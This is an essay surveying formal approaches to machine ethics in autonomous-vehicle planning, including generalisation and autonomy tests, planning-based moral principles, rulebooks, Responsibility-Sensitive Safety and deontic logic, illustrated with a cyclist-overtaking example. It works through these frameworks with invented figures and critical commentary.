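The generalisation principle requires that the agent can rationally believe her reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as she does. Take a man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everybody with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock them up, and he could no longer get away with it. In symbols, an action plan passes only if

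$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that", $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\forall x$ means "for every agent $x$". The driving example is an ambulance whose software uses the siren whenever it would shorten the trip. If all ambulances did this on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the sirens would no longer save time.

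Kim and colleagues use observation to determine whether drivers would really ignore them. Moral theory supplies the proposition that has to be true, and data about drivers show whether it is. Kim and colleagues separate these roles because a machine that learns its ethics purely by imitating people will also copy their bad behaviour.

The autonomy principle forbids an action plan that the agent must believe to be inconsistent with somebody else's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. The agent's action plan is consistent with $b$'s action plan, $C'(b) \Rightarrow_b A'(b)$, when

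$$\Diamond_a P\big(A(a)\wedge A'(b)\big)\ \vee\ \Diamond_a \neg P\big(C(a)\wedge C'(b)\big)$$

So the agent must be able to believe either that both actions can happen or that the two sets of reasons can never apply together. The second allows some coercion. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and a bystander drags her out of the path of a car she has not noticed. The bystander respects her autonomy, because her reasons for crossing applied only if no cars were coming.

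The utilitarian principle requires the agent to be able to believe that no other ethical action would do more good:

$$\Diamond_a \forall A'\big(E(C(a),A'(a)) \rightarrow u(C(a),A(a)) \ge u(C(a),A'(a))\big)$$

The function $u$ gives the total expected welfare of everyone affected, and $E$ picks out the available actions that pass the other two tests. Kim and colleagues apply this to a car that joins a busy road without waiting for a gap. This may be acceptable where drivers expect it and make allowances, but elsewhere it risks an accident, and waiting does more good. Someone who holds utilitarianism as a complete moral theory would object that the other two tests can exclude the action with the best total result.

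### A pedestrian ahead and a car behind

In Kim and colleagues' main driving example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely. The agent has the same two facts to reason from whatever she does, and must either slam on the brakes or not. The autonomy test goes as follows:

1. Braking could interfere with the driver behind, who has some action plan that an injury would prevent, such as driving home. But the car behind may stop in time, so the agent can rationally believe that braking and driving home are both possible. Braking passes, even if a rear-end collision is likely.
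2. Not braking could interfere with the pedestrian, who also has action plans that death or serious injury would prevent. The agent cannot rationally believe that the car will carry on and the pedestrian will still be able to carry these out. She also has no grounds for thinking that the two sets of reasons cannot apply together. Not braking fails.

Braking is the only option left, so there is no need to compare welfare. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier draft by Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), adds that this is not a trolley problem, because braking might cause no accident, while failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian.

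The verdict is surely right, but the argument for it assumes that the pedestrian is certain to die if the car does not brake. If he had a 1 in 100 chance of leaping clear, the agent could believe that not braking is consistent with his survival, just as she could believe that the car behind would stop. Both options would then pass the deontological test, and she would have to choose between them on utilitarian grounds. Comparing the expected harms would almost certainly still favour braking.

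Everyday driving is nearly always like this second version. A car that squeezes past a cyclist usually leaves him unhurt, so its designer can believe the pass is consistent with his riding home. The autonomy test therefore doesn't rule it out.

Hooker and Kim (2018) give a stronger version, called joint autonomy, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. It forbids an action plan that is bound to interfere with somebody in a group, even if nobody can tell whom, as when a person throws a bomb into a crowd. This looks more useful for a fleet, because a company whose cars squeeze past a million cyclists can be fairly sure that some will get hurt. But any large fleet will eventually hurt someone, however carefully it drives, so the principle seems to forbid driving altogether unless road users have consented to some of the risk. Kim and colleagues allow for such consent, as when someone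 volunteers for a drug trial, but it is much less clear that a cyclist consents to any risk by using the road.

### Why the description of the reasons matters

The generalisation test seems better suited to the cyclist and the double solid line, since road markings only work if most people respect them. A designer's software also runs in every car of the fleet, which makes "what if everyone did this?" a practical question for her. But the answer depends on what she says her reasons are:

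| Reasons for crossing the line | If every vehicle crossed for these reasons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cyclist is slow, the passenger is late for a meeting, there is no legal passing place, and the opposite lane is visibly empty | Crossings stay rare and still save time | Passes |
| Crossing saves time, and the opposite lane is visibly empty | Crossings become common, but the lane is still empty whenever a car crosses | Probably passes |
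| Crossing saves time, and the car can get away with it | Road authorities bring in cameras or barriers | Fails |

The car makes the same movement in every row. The middle row is uncertain because authorities might respond with barriers there too, which would make crossing impossible.

Anscombe raised this difficulty in 1958, when she complained that Kant's version of the test was useless without some rule about which descriptions of an action are relevant. A description can be so detailed that it fits very few situations, and then little would change if everyone acted on it.

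Hooker and Kim respond by requiring an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning accurately. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren because heavy traffic would make him late for an appointment with his boss. That situation is rare enough to pass the generalisation test. But suppose he would also use the siren if engine trouble made him late to collect his children. Then his real reason is that it is important to be on time, not that he is meeting his boss or stuck in traffic. A plan based on that reason fails the test, because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver acted on it.

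The designer of a car can likewise ask whether she would let it cross the line to pass a tractor or to get somebody to dinner. If she would, the description no longer includes the cyclist and the meeting, and the top row of the table no longer applies to her.

This requirement deals with people who pad their reasons to pass the test, but not with people whose reasons really are narrow. A designer who sincerely thinks that only important meetings justify crossing would pass, however arbitrary this seems to everyone else. Kim and colleagues keep the requirement, asking for "the most general set of conditions" that the agent takes as justifying the action, but they give no procedure for finding it. Hooker and Kim accept that humans must identify the maximal action plans, and say their approach needs human judgement "only in matters of fact". That seems optimistic for a car company, because dozens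 of engineers may have agreed on a rule for different reasons, in which case there may be no fact about what the reason was.

### Judging a sequence of actions

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) do not use reasons of this kind. They define an action plan as a sequence of actions. An engineer specifies a goal and gives each action and each fact a moral value, which is negative for bad ones, zero for neutral ones and positive for good ones. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. They judge whole sequences because a step can look wrong by itself and still be worthwhile. For instance, moving into the opposite lane achieves nothing until the car has passed the cyclist.

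They formalise six principles. For a sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$ that ends in state $s_n$:

- The **deontological** principle permits it if no action is bad in itself, so $u(a_i) \ge 0$ for every $i$.
- The **utilitarian** principle permits it if no reachable state is better than the final one, so $u(s_n) \ge u(s')$ for every reachable $s'$.
- The **do-no-harm** principle permits it if leaving out some or all of the actions would not have prevented any bad fact in the final state.
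- The **Asimovian** principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, permits it if no alternative sequence would have prevented any bad fact in the final state.
- The **do-no-instrumental-harm** principle permits it if no bad fact in the final state was a means to the goal. A bad fact was a means if removing it from the effects of some of the actions, and changing nothing else, would have stopped the goal from coming about.
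- The **double-effect** principle permits it if no action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive total value.

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and is mainly used to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues show this with two trolley cases. In the original case, a bystander pulls a lever to divert the trolley from five people toward one. In the other, the bystander pushes a big man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The utilitarian principle permits both actions. The double-effect principle permits pulling the lever, because the one person's death isn't what saves the five. It forbids pushing the man, because his death is the means of saving them and because pushing him is bad in itself.

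In a small model of the cyclist case, only the utilitarian and double-effect principles agree on all three of the car's options. The goal is for the passenger to be on time. Being on time is worth +3, being late −3, a frightened cyclist −4 and a crossed line −1. Squeezing past is also bad as an act (−1) because it endangers someone, while the other actions are neutral. The final state is worth −3 if the car waits, 3 − 4 = −1 if it squeezes past, and 3 − 1 = +2 if it crosses the line to pass.

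| Principle | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross and pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Utilitarian | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Do no harm | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Asimovian | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Double effect | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

The do-no-harm principle permits waiting because no action by the car makes the passenger late. The Asimovian principle forbids every option, as it does in both trolley cases, because each leaves some harm that another would have avoided. The test for instrumental harm doesn't rule out squeezing past, because the cyclist's fear doesn't help the car get by. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), which builds moral considerations into how an agent carries out its tasks, also notes that moral frameworks may differ on when the agent should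 deviate from a task.

The verdicts also depend on the values assigned to acts and consequences. If lateness is treated as the absence of a benefit and given a value of 0, the Asimovian principle permits waiting. If crossing a solid line is treated as bad in itself, the deontological and double-effect principles forbid the pass. The engineer who assigns these values is therefore making moral decisions.

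Even when the values look reasonable, the structure of the model can produce an absurd verdict. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that used the double-effect principle and did not evacuate its residents from a fire at night. The residents needed light to get out, but the developers had given "lights on" a value of −1 because it consumes resources. This small harm was a means to the evacuation, so the evacuation was impermissible even though the residents' safety was worth +10. The developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means. They conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough to show that such a system is correct, because many of them would have missed the problem.

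The cyclist model could easily go wrong in the same way. The table treats the car's position in the opposite lane as a morally neutral fact, separate from the crossed line. If an engineer uses a single fact both to record the offence and as the precondition for passing, removing that fact stops the car from passing. The offence is then a means, so the double-effect principle forbids the pass.

Writing rules and values by hand is also slow. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) have a language model draft rules from broad principles such as beneficence. A person then edits the rules and rates the importance of their moral features from 1 to 5. In one example, a car may take an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs a doctor, but not for a leisure trip. The software turns the ratings into costs for a standard planning program. In an earlier evaluation, the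 method generated code successfully 82.2% of the time, which Zhong and colleagues call promising but not exceptional.

### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how difficult each check is in the worst case. The deontological check is easy because a computer looks at each action once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of actions.

The do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect checks are co-NP-complete. A sequence breaks the do-no-harm principle if omitting some combination of its actions would have avoided a harm. Finding one such combination proves a violation, but a computer may have to go through every combination to show that the sequence complies. The number of combinations grows from 4 for two actions to more than a billion for 30.

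The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes them harder still. Both compare the plan with everything else the car could have done, so they are as hard as finding a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal.

These results don't matter for a car with three options, but they do go against the common impression that utilitarianism is the natural theory for computers because it only involves adding up numbers. A planner can quickly find the best of a few dozen candidate trajectories, but the utilitarian principle, as Lindner and colleagues define it, requires the best reachable outcome.

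### Ranking action plans by values over time

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares action plans with one another instead of sorting them into permissible and impermissible. It expresses values in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", so a value can apply to a whole course of events, as in "the car never crosses a solid line". Lindner and colleagues look at the final state, so they need an extra fact to record that the car crossed the line earlier.

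The values are ranked lexically, so a lower-ranked value counts only between options that tie on every higher-ranked one. The agent's own goals are placed in the same ranking, at a level Grandi and colleagues call the agent's degree of morality. Their example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds someone in its way. It can sound an air-horn, or it can ask the person to move and wait until they do. Normally, not annoying people ranks above arriving without delay, so the robot asks. When the delivery is urgent and for a surgery, arriving without delay moves up a level and the robot uses the horn. Near an operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent, because safety still ranks highest.

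In the cyclist example, suppose the car's first priority is never to frighten a cyclist, its second is never to cross a solid line, and its third is to arrive on time. The car waits, but if the passenger needs a hospital and arriving on time becomes the second priority, it crosses the line. It doesn't squeeze past under either ranking, because that would frighten the cyclist. Unlike a sum of costs, a ranking gives a simple explanation for any preference between two action plans, because one level always decides it.

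Comparing two action plans in this way is computationally easy, but checking that no better plan exists is again PSPACE-complete. Grandi and colleagues also assume a known environment in which every action has a definite result, and they acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that come in degrees, such as a cyclist's safety.

### The many trajectories within "overtake"

Whether an overtaking car frightens the cyclist depends on how closely and how fast it passes, and the action "overtake" specifies neither. Suryana and colleagues consider four candidate trajectories, three of which are overtakes with different gaps. In the models above, all three are the same sequence of actions, so they get the same verdict under every principle. Suppose the tightest pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the cyclist and the widest has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The models cannot represent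 this tenfold difference in risk. Kim and colleagues use expected welfare, but they assign it to an action under given conditions, and "overtake" has no single collision probability.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that Lindner and colleagues' approach assumes determinism. In Kolker and colleagues' method, an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities, and several moral theories can evaluate each outcome. For each possible outcome, the method checks whether another choice would have avoided a moral violation and had a lower probability of causing it. It then favours the choice least likely to end in this kind of regret. They test it on a scenario in which a diabetic man must decide whether to take his neighbour's insulin without permission.

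This would allow a car to weigh the risk of overtaking against the drawbacks of waiting, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, which depend on the car's trajectory. An engineer could divide "overtake" into narrower actions, such as passing at 30 km/h with a gap of 1.5 m, but ten speeds and ten gaps would turn one action into a hundred, each with its own probabilities and moral values. She would then more or less be generating candidate trajectories, and would need principles that apply directly to positions and speeds.

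## Duties in the trajectory planner as constraints and ranked rules

An engineer can write a duty as a condition on the car's positions and speeds. "Do not hit the cyclist" becomes an area of road that the car may not enter while he is in it, and "do not cross the double line" becomes a limit on how far left the car may go. At Stanford University, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match constraints with deontology and costs with consequentialism in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, and then ask which form suits each aim of driving. In the same line of work, *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that a vehicle has to meet society's expectations for driving, and that these expectations rest on moral questions. Rakow and Schwammberger take up this premise in discussing road culture.

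### The Stanford steering controller

Gerdes and Thornton start with a controller that has no moral content. It compares the car's predicted path with a desired path at $N$ points and minimises

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the distance from the desired path at point $i$, $\delta$ is the steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights. Raising $C_2$ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path. With only these two costs, the car would drive smoothly down the middle of its lane but would not avoid obstacles.

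They add collision avoidance as a constraint for both moral and technical reasons. They argue that not hitting a pedestrian clearly ranks above smooth steering, and that a very large weight on collisions would obscure this ranking. Also, when one cost is many orders of magnitude larger than another, the optimisation becomes numerically unstable and can produce abrupt or extreme commands. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake overwhelms every other consideration.

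Gerdes and Thornton choose a duty to avoid collisions rather than a broader duty to prevent harm, because a car's sensors can usually tell a cyclist from a van but can't reliably predict how badly a crash would harm either. They propose three rules in the style of Isaac Asimov. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break one of the first two. They accept that this ordering can give a worse total result, since a pedestrian's bruise may be a smaller loss to society than a wrecked building. They think society might tolerate this in return for a clear respect for human life.

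Traffic law, on the other hand, becomes a cost. Gerdes and Thornton argue that people already treat it as one. Drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed the speed limit, and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. This is good evidence of what other drivers expect, but a deontologist could reply that it only shows how common wrongdoing is. The better argument is that strict obedience can obstruct traffic, because a car that stops behind an obstacle instead of crossing the line adds to the obstacle for everyone behind it.

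Gerdes and Thornton simulate this case on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car brakes to a stop and stays there. In a passing zone, they lower the penalty for crossing the centre line, and the car passes on the left when there is no oncoming traffic. Where passing is forbidden because drivers cannot see far enough, they keep that penalty high and let the car use the shoulder if it is safe.

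Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested this on a real vehicle, on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, and showed how the car's behaviour depended on the weights and on the choice between costs and constraints. The car used a model predictive steering controller, which optimises the steering over a short horizon, carries out the first part of the result, and then optimises again. Thornton drew on virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help set the weights for following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying the law. In Gerdes and Thornton's examples, an automated taxi might give more weight to comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an ambulance might leave pedestrians a wider margin.

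The vehicle tests are good evidence that engineers can build such a controller, but not that any particular weights are right. Virtue ethics doesn't help much in choosing the weights, because a considerate chauffeur's driving could fit many different values of $C_2$.

### When no trajectory meets every constraint

Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the cyclist falls 10 m ahead of it. Even if the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it will reach him at about 21 km/h. It can avoid him only by swerving over the double line. If both "do not hit him" and "do not cross" are hard constraints, the optimisation has no solution, but the car still needs a trajectory.

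The usual remedy, which Gerdes and Thornton adopt, is to let each constraint give way at a price. If the original constraint $m$ was $g_m(x)\le 0$, the problem becomes

$$\text{minimise}\quad J + \sum_m \lambda_m s_m \qquad\text{subject to}\quad g_m(x)\le s_m,\quad s_m\ge 0$$

The slack variable $s_m$ measures how far the trajectory violates constraint $m$, and $\lambda_m$ is the penalty per unit of violation. If the penalties are high enough, the slack stays at zero whenever some trajectory satisfies all the constraints. When none does, the penalties determine which constraint the planner violates. If hitting the cyclist has a much higher penalty than crossing the line, the car swerves across the line.

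Gerdes and Thornton call the result a hybrid, in which the car follows deontological rules until it reaches a dilemma and then resolves the dilemma in a consequentialist way. That seems right, but it means the ranking of duties is only approximate in the situations where it matters. If the penalty were 1,000 per metre of overlap with the cyclist's body and 10 per metre over the line, the planner would accept an overlap of just under 1 cm to avoid going another metre over the line. Engineers can add a safety buffer around the cyclist, but the penalties would still let the planner trade one violation for the other.

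### Rulebooks

Ranking the rules removes the need for the exchange rate. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked the rules for its cars. A rule $r$ is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome $x$ violates it, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car must still take the least terrible option when every option is terrible.

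For this reason, Censi and colleagues focus mainly on what a rule requires once the car has to break it. A speed rule that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it does not reward a speeding car for slowing down. They suggest measuring how long the car spends above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

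A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which may be incomplete. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

where $r' > r$ means that $r'$ has higher priority. In other words, doing worse on one rule is excusable only if the car does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this amounts to a lexical ranking like the one Grandi and colleagues use for values.

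Censi and colleagues ran the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, on a scene similar to the cyclist case, with a stationary vehicle partly blocking the way. One rule measured how far the car left its lane. Another measured how far the smallest sideways gap on trajectory $x$, $l_x$, fell short of a minimum clearance $C_0$, using $\max(0, C_0 - l_x)$. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close.

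Without the threshold $C_0$, a gap of 1.51 m would beat a gap of 1.50 m on the clearance rule, and the planner would never reach the rules below. Once both gaps exceed the threshold, they tie, and the lower-ranked rules can affect the choice. A maximum acceptable risk can play a similar role in planners that estimate harm. Choosing the threshold is therefore a large part of the moral decision. Censi and colleagues suggest that cars could learn $C_0$ from data to suit the local driving culture.

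Exchange rates also return when two rules share a rank. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which ranks trajectories in the same way, distinguishes equivalent rules from incomparable ones, which have no order between them. Censi and colleagues let developers merge equivalent rules into a weighted sum. In one of their experiments, this weighting affects the path the car takes when it changes lanes before a junction. They had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code, and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. A ranking of that size would probably keep safety from being traded against other goals, but leave many trade-offs among lower-priority rules.

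### Three trajectories and four ways to choose

The differences are easier to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Trajectory | Crosses the line | Harm | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the cyclist | No | 4 | 40 s |
| Wide pass | Yes | 2 | 3 s |
| Tight pass inside the lane | No | 10 | 3 s |

To compare harm with delay, suppose at first that one unit of harm counts as much as 10 seconds.

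| Method | Choice | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard legal constraint, then lowest total cost | Follow | The wide pass is ineligible, and 40 + 40 = 80 beats 100 + 3 = 103 |
| Law first, then harm, then delay | Follow | Two trajectories tie on law, and 4 beats 10 |
| Harm first | Wide pass | 2 is the lowest harm |
| Weighted sum, crossing costs 30 s | Wide pass | 30 + 20 + 3 = 53 beats 80 and 103 |
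| Weighted sum, crossing costs 100 s | Follow | 80 beats 103 and 123 |

Suppose that a unit of harm counts as only 5 seconds. Under the hard legal constraint, following the cyclist totals 20 + 40 = 60 seconds and the tight pass totals 50 + 3 = 53, so the car takes the tight pass. It would do so whenever a unit of harm counts as less than about 6.2 seconds. The planner also chooses the tight pass if it ranks law first and delay second. A planner that never breaks the traffic law can therefore choose the most harmful of the three trajectories, because the law on the line rules out the safest way to save time.

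Ranking harm first has a different weakness. If the planner found an even wider pass with harm 1.9 and a delay of ten minutes, it would have to choose that pass, because no delay can outweigh a difference on the top rule. The passenger might reasonably object that reducing harm by a twentieth isn't worth the wait. A threshold would help here too.

An incomplete ranking perhaps gives the most attractive result. Suppose the rulebook puts both law and harm above delay, but doesn't rank them against each other. Following then beats the tight pass, because it is equally lawful and less harmful, and its longer delay can't outweigh that. But following and the wide pass are incomparable, since following is better on law and the wide pass is better on harm. The rulebook therefore rules out the tight pass without settling whether safety outranks the line. Somebody still has to decide that before the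 car can choose between the other two options, and Censi and colleagues say that the important priorities should come from national regulation after public discussion, not from engineers.

The hard legal constraint and the law-first ranking give the same result here because a lawful trajectory exists. When the cyclist falls 10 m ahead, every trajectory that stays on the right side of the line hits him. The car then hits him under either a hard legal constraint with no rule against collisions or a ranking that puts the law above avoiding harm. Adding a second hard constraint against collisions leaves the planner with no permitted trajectory, while ranking harm avoidance first makes the car swerve.

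### Law, duty and constraint

Papers on ethical planning often use "rule" to mean a law, a moral duty or a mathematical constraint. The ban on crossing the double line is a law, while the obligation not to endanger the cyclist is a moral duty that would exist without the line. A constraint is one way to write either into a planner.

A duty does not have to be absolute. Goodall mentions an early ethics program, W.D., which drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that we have several duties, each of which a more pressing one can outweigh. A cost might represent such a duty fairly well, but a hard constraint would do so badly. Conversely, a utilitarian could favour a hard constraint against crossing solid lines if she thought cars would misjudge when to make exceptions.

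One of Censi and colleagues' experiments shows that avoiding legal fault can increase harm. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of an automated car, one in each lane, and approach slowly. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid both. With one rule for all collisions, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions takes priority over avoiding others, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

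Ranking by fault protects the manufacturer, but that is a poor moral reason to accept a harder crash. Goodall rejects the idea that a car behaves ethically whenever it isn't liable, since it should also protect people who are at fault. A better reason for the same choice is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and shouldn't be drawn into the crash.

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) build on this thought in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. Co-author Gerdes worked with people at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the project grew out of asking whether Ford's policy of always following the law applies to automated driving. D'Amato and colleagues see driving as a social contract. On this view, a car meets its ethical obligations by meeting the duty of care it legally owes each road user, and it has no further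 obligation to produce the best overall outcome.

The law in this sense is broader than the traffic code. Many American states accept a necessity defence, under which a person may break a rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm if there is no reasonable alternative. In a case about reckless driving to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court found that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane when it is prudent to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from his bike lane that way. The ruling applies only in Texas, but it somewhat weakens the example of the car that waits behind a branch, which Goodall borrows from the philosopher Patrick Lin.

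D'Amato and colleagues translate their principles into distances around the car. Inside a large envelope for comfort is a smaller one for the duty of care, and inside that is one that marks a collision. When the planner can't find a trajectory that satisfies everything, it relaxes its requirements in stages:

1. It gives up comfort, while keeping its distance from everyone and obeying the traffic code.
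2. If somebody has come too close, it keeps its distance from everyone else, obeys the code, and restores the lost distance within a reasonable time.
3. If it predicts a collision that no lawful trajectory avoids, it may break the code, provided it keeps its distance from everyone else and can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
4. If that fails too, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the collision, still without endangering anyone else.

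When a pedestrian steps out, the car may cross a double yellow line into an empty lane. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as possible and hits the pedestrian. A utilitarian would consider the oncoming car's speed, since a low-speed crash between two cars may only dent them. D'Amato and colleagues refuse to compare the harms this way, citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who drew on Ronald Dworkin's remark that "Rights trump utility".

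This procedure differs from ranking harm above law because the law can be broken only to avoid an imminent collision. In the three-trajectory example, a harm-first planner crosses the line to reduce harm from 4 to 2. D'Amato and colleagues' planner follows the cyclist if the line is an unambiguous rule and no collision is imminent. Whether the line is unambiguous is somewhat debatable. Where the code lets drivers cross to avoid an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would count a double-parked vehicle as one, but a moving cyclist is less obviously an obstruction.

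Gerdes thus co-wrote both the 2016 case for treating traffic law as a cost and the 2022 case for strict compliance. D'Amato and colleagues argue that weighing the code against other aims ignores the guidance that courts provide. They add that if automated vehicles comply, legislators keep some control, because changes to the code will directly change how the vehicles drive. They accept that strict compliance may slow people down, and want developers who think a rule is pointless to take it up with regulators. This position fits the democratic objection that Mecacci and colleagues raised against designers who program cars to break rules, but it offers little to the passenger who has a meeting in 20 minutes.

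The weakest part of the proposal is that it equates ethics with legal duty. A social contract may explain why drivers should generally obey the law, but the law can set the duty of care too low, and a car that met it could still treat cyclists badly. D'Amato and colleagues explain well what a company can defend in court, but the company may owe cyclists more than that.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

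A planner can apply a duty of care only when someone turns "reasonable distance" into metres. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS defines safe distances ahead and to the side, and a proper response when the car is too close. The rules somewhat resemble the generalisation test, because there would be no collisions if everyone followed them. A car must also try to avoid crashes that other people cause, as long as this doesn't bring it too close to somebody else.

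For a car travelling at speed $v_r$ behind a road user travelling at $v_f$, the minimum distance is

$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

This covers a bad case in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as $b_{max}$, while the car behind keeps accelerating at $a$ for its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{min}$. With invented values of $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 6$ m/s², a car approaching at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 13 km/h must keep about 34 m away. Once the car has slowed to the cyclist's speed, it needs about 3.6 m.

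As the second number shows, the formula covers only the duty not to hit the cyclist. A car could follow 4 m behind him for ten minutes and still satisfy it, though this would be very unpleasant for him. A duty not to intimidate him would need a separate rule.

In another respect, the formula is too strict. D'Amato and colleagues note that the RSS following distance is considerably greater than the legal duty of care requires, because it is meant to guarantee no collision. They warn that too large an envelope could stop a car from taking an evasive action that would have worked. For example, the car could not change lanes to avoid a crash if entering any gap in the next lane counted as a breach of duty.

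Censi and colleagues say that ranking at-fault collisions above others "fully captures" the concept of RSS. This seems too strong. Their ranking captures the idea that blame matters, but a planner also needs RSS's safe distances to determine who would be to blame.

### Obligations derived from possible futures

RSS may also permit things its designers would not want. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, expressed part of RSS in a formal logic and showed that it allows a car to facilitate an accident. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and the problem appeared only when they worked out what the rules jointly imply. They similarly criticize putting ethics into costs and constraints, because engineers usually can't say what a given choice of weights commits the car to.

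The paper's logic has to distinguish four statements that ordinary planning logic treats as the same. A car that *will* change lanes may be sliding on ice, whereas a car that *sees to it* that it changes lanes brings the change about. A car that *can* change lanes might not do so, and one that *ought* to might fail to. In the temporal logics that engineers commonly use to verify machines, "always $p$" implies $p$, so if "ought" meant "always", a car would automatically meet every obligation. Such a logic also can't express what a car should do after breaking a duty, such as returning to its lane after crossing the line.

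Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic by the philosopher John Horty. It represents the future as a branching tree, in which each complete branch has a value. An action $K$ is the set of branches that remain possible after the car takes it. The car *guarantees* a statement $A$ if $A$ is true on all of those branches. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other road users do, and strictly better in some case. The optimal actions are those that nothing dominates. When the car has finitely many actions, it ought to see to it that $A$ exactly when

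$$K \subseteq |A| \quad\text{for every optimal action } K$$

where $|A|$ is the set of branches on which $A$ is true.

Here is how this works for the cyclist, again with invented values, where higher is better:

| Action | The opposite lane stays empty | A lorry appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Cross the line and pass | 8 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 2 | 2 |

Waiting dominates squeezing past because it is better in both columns. Neither waiting nor crossing dominates the other, so both are optimal. The car is therefore obliged not to squeeze past, since both optimal actions guarantee that it won't. It is not obliged to stay in its lane or to leave it. If the car can see far enough ahead to exclude a lorry, the second column disappears, crossing becomes the only optimal action, and the car ought to cross.

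Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker for this logic, a program that takes a model of a system and determines whether the system has a given obligation. They ran it on a highway driving controller from earlier research. They proved how obligations carry over in time. For example, if someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, she ought to go tomorrow.

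The car's duties come entirely from the values of the branches, so this is not deontology in the moral sense, despite the vocabulary of obligation. A duty to respect the line exists only if the engineer gives worse values to the branches where the car crosses it. A deontologist could choose such values. The logic does not require this, but it lets her check whether the values she chose have produced the duties she wanted.

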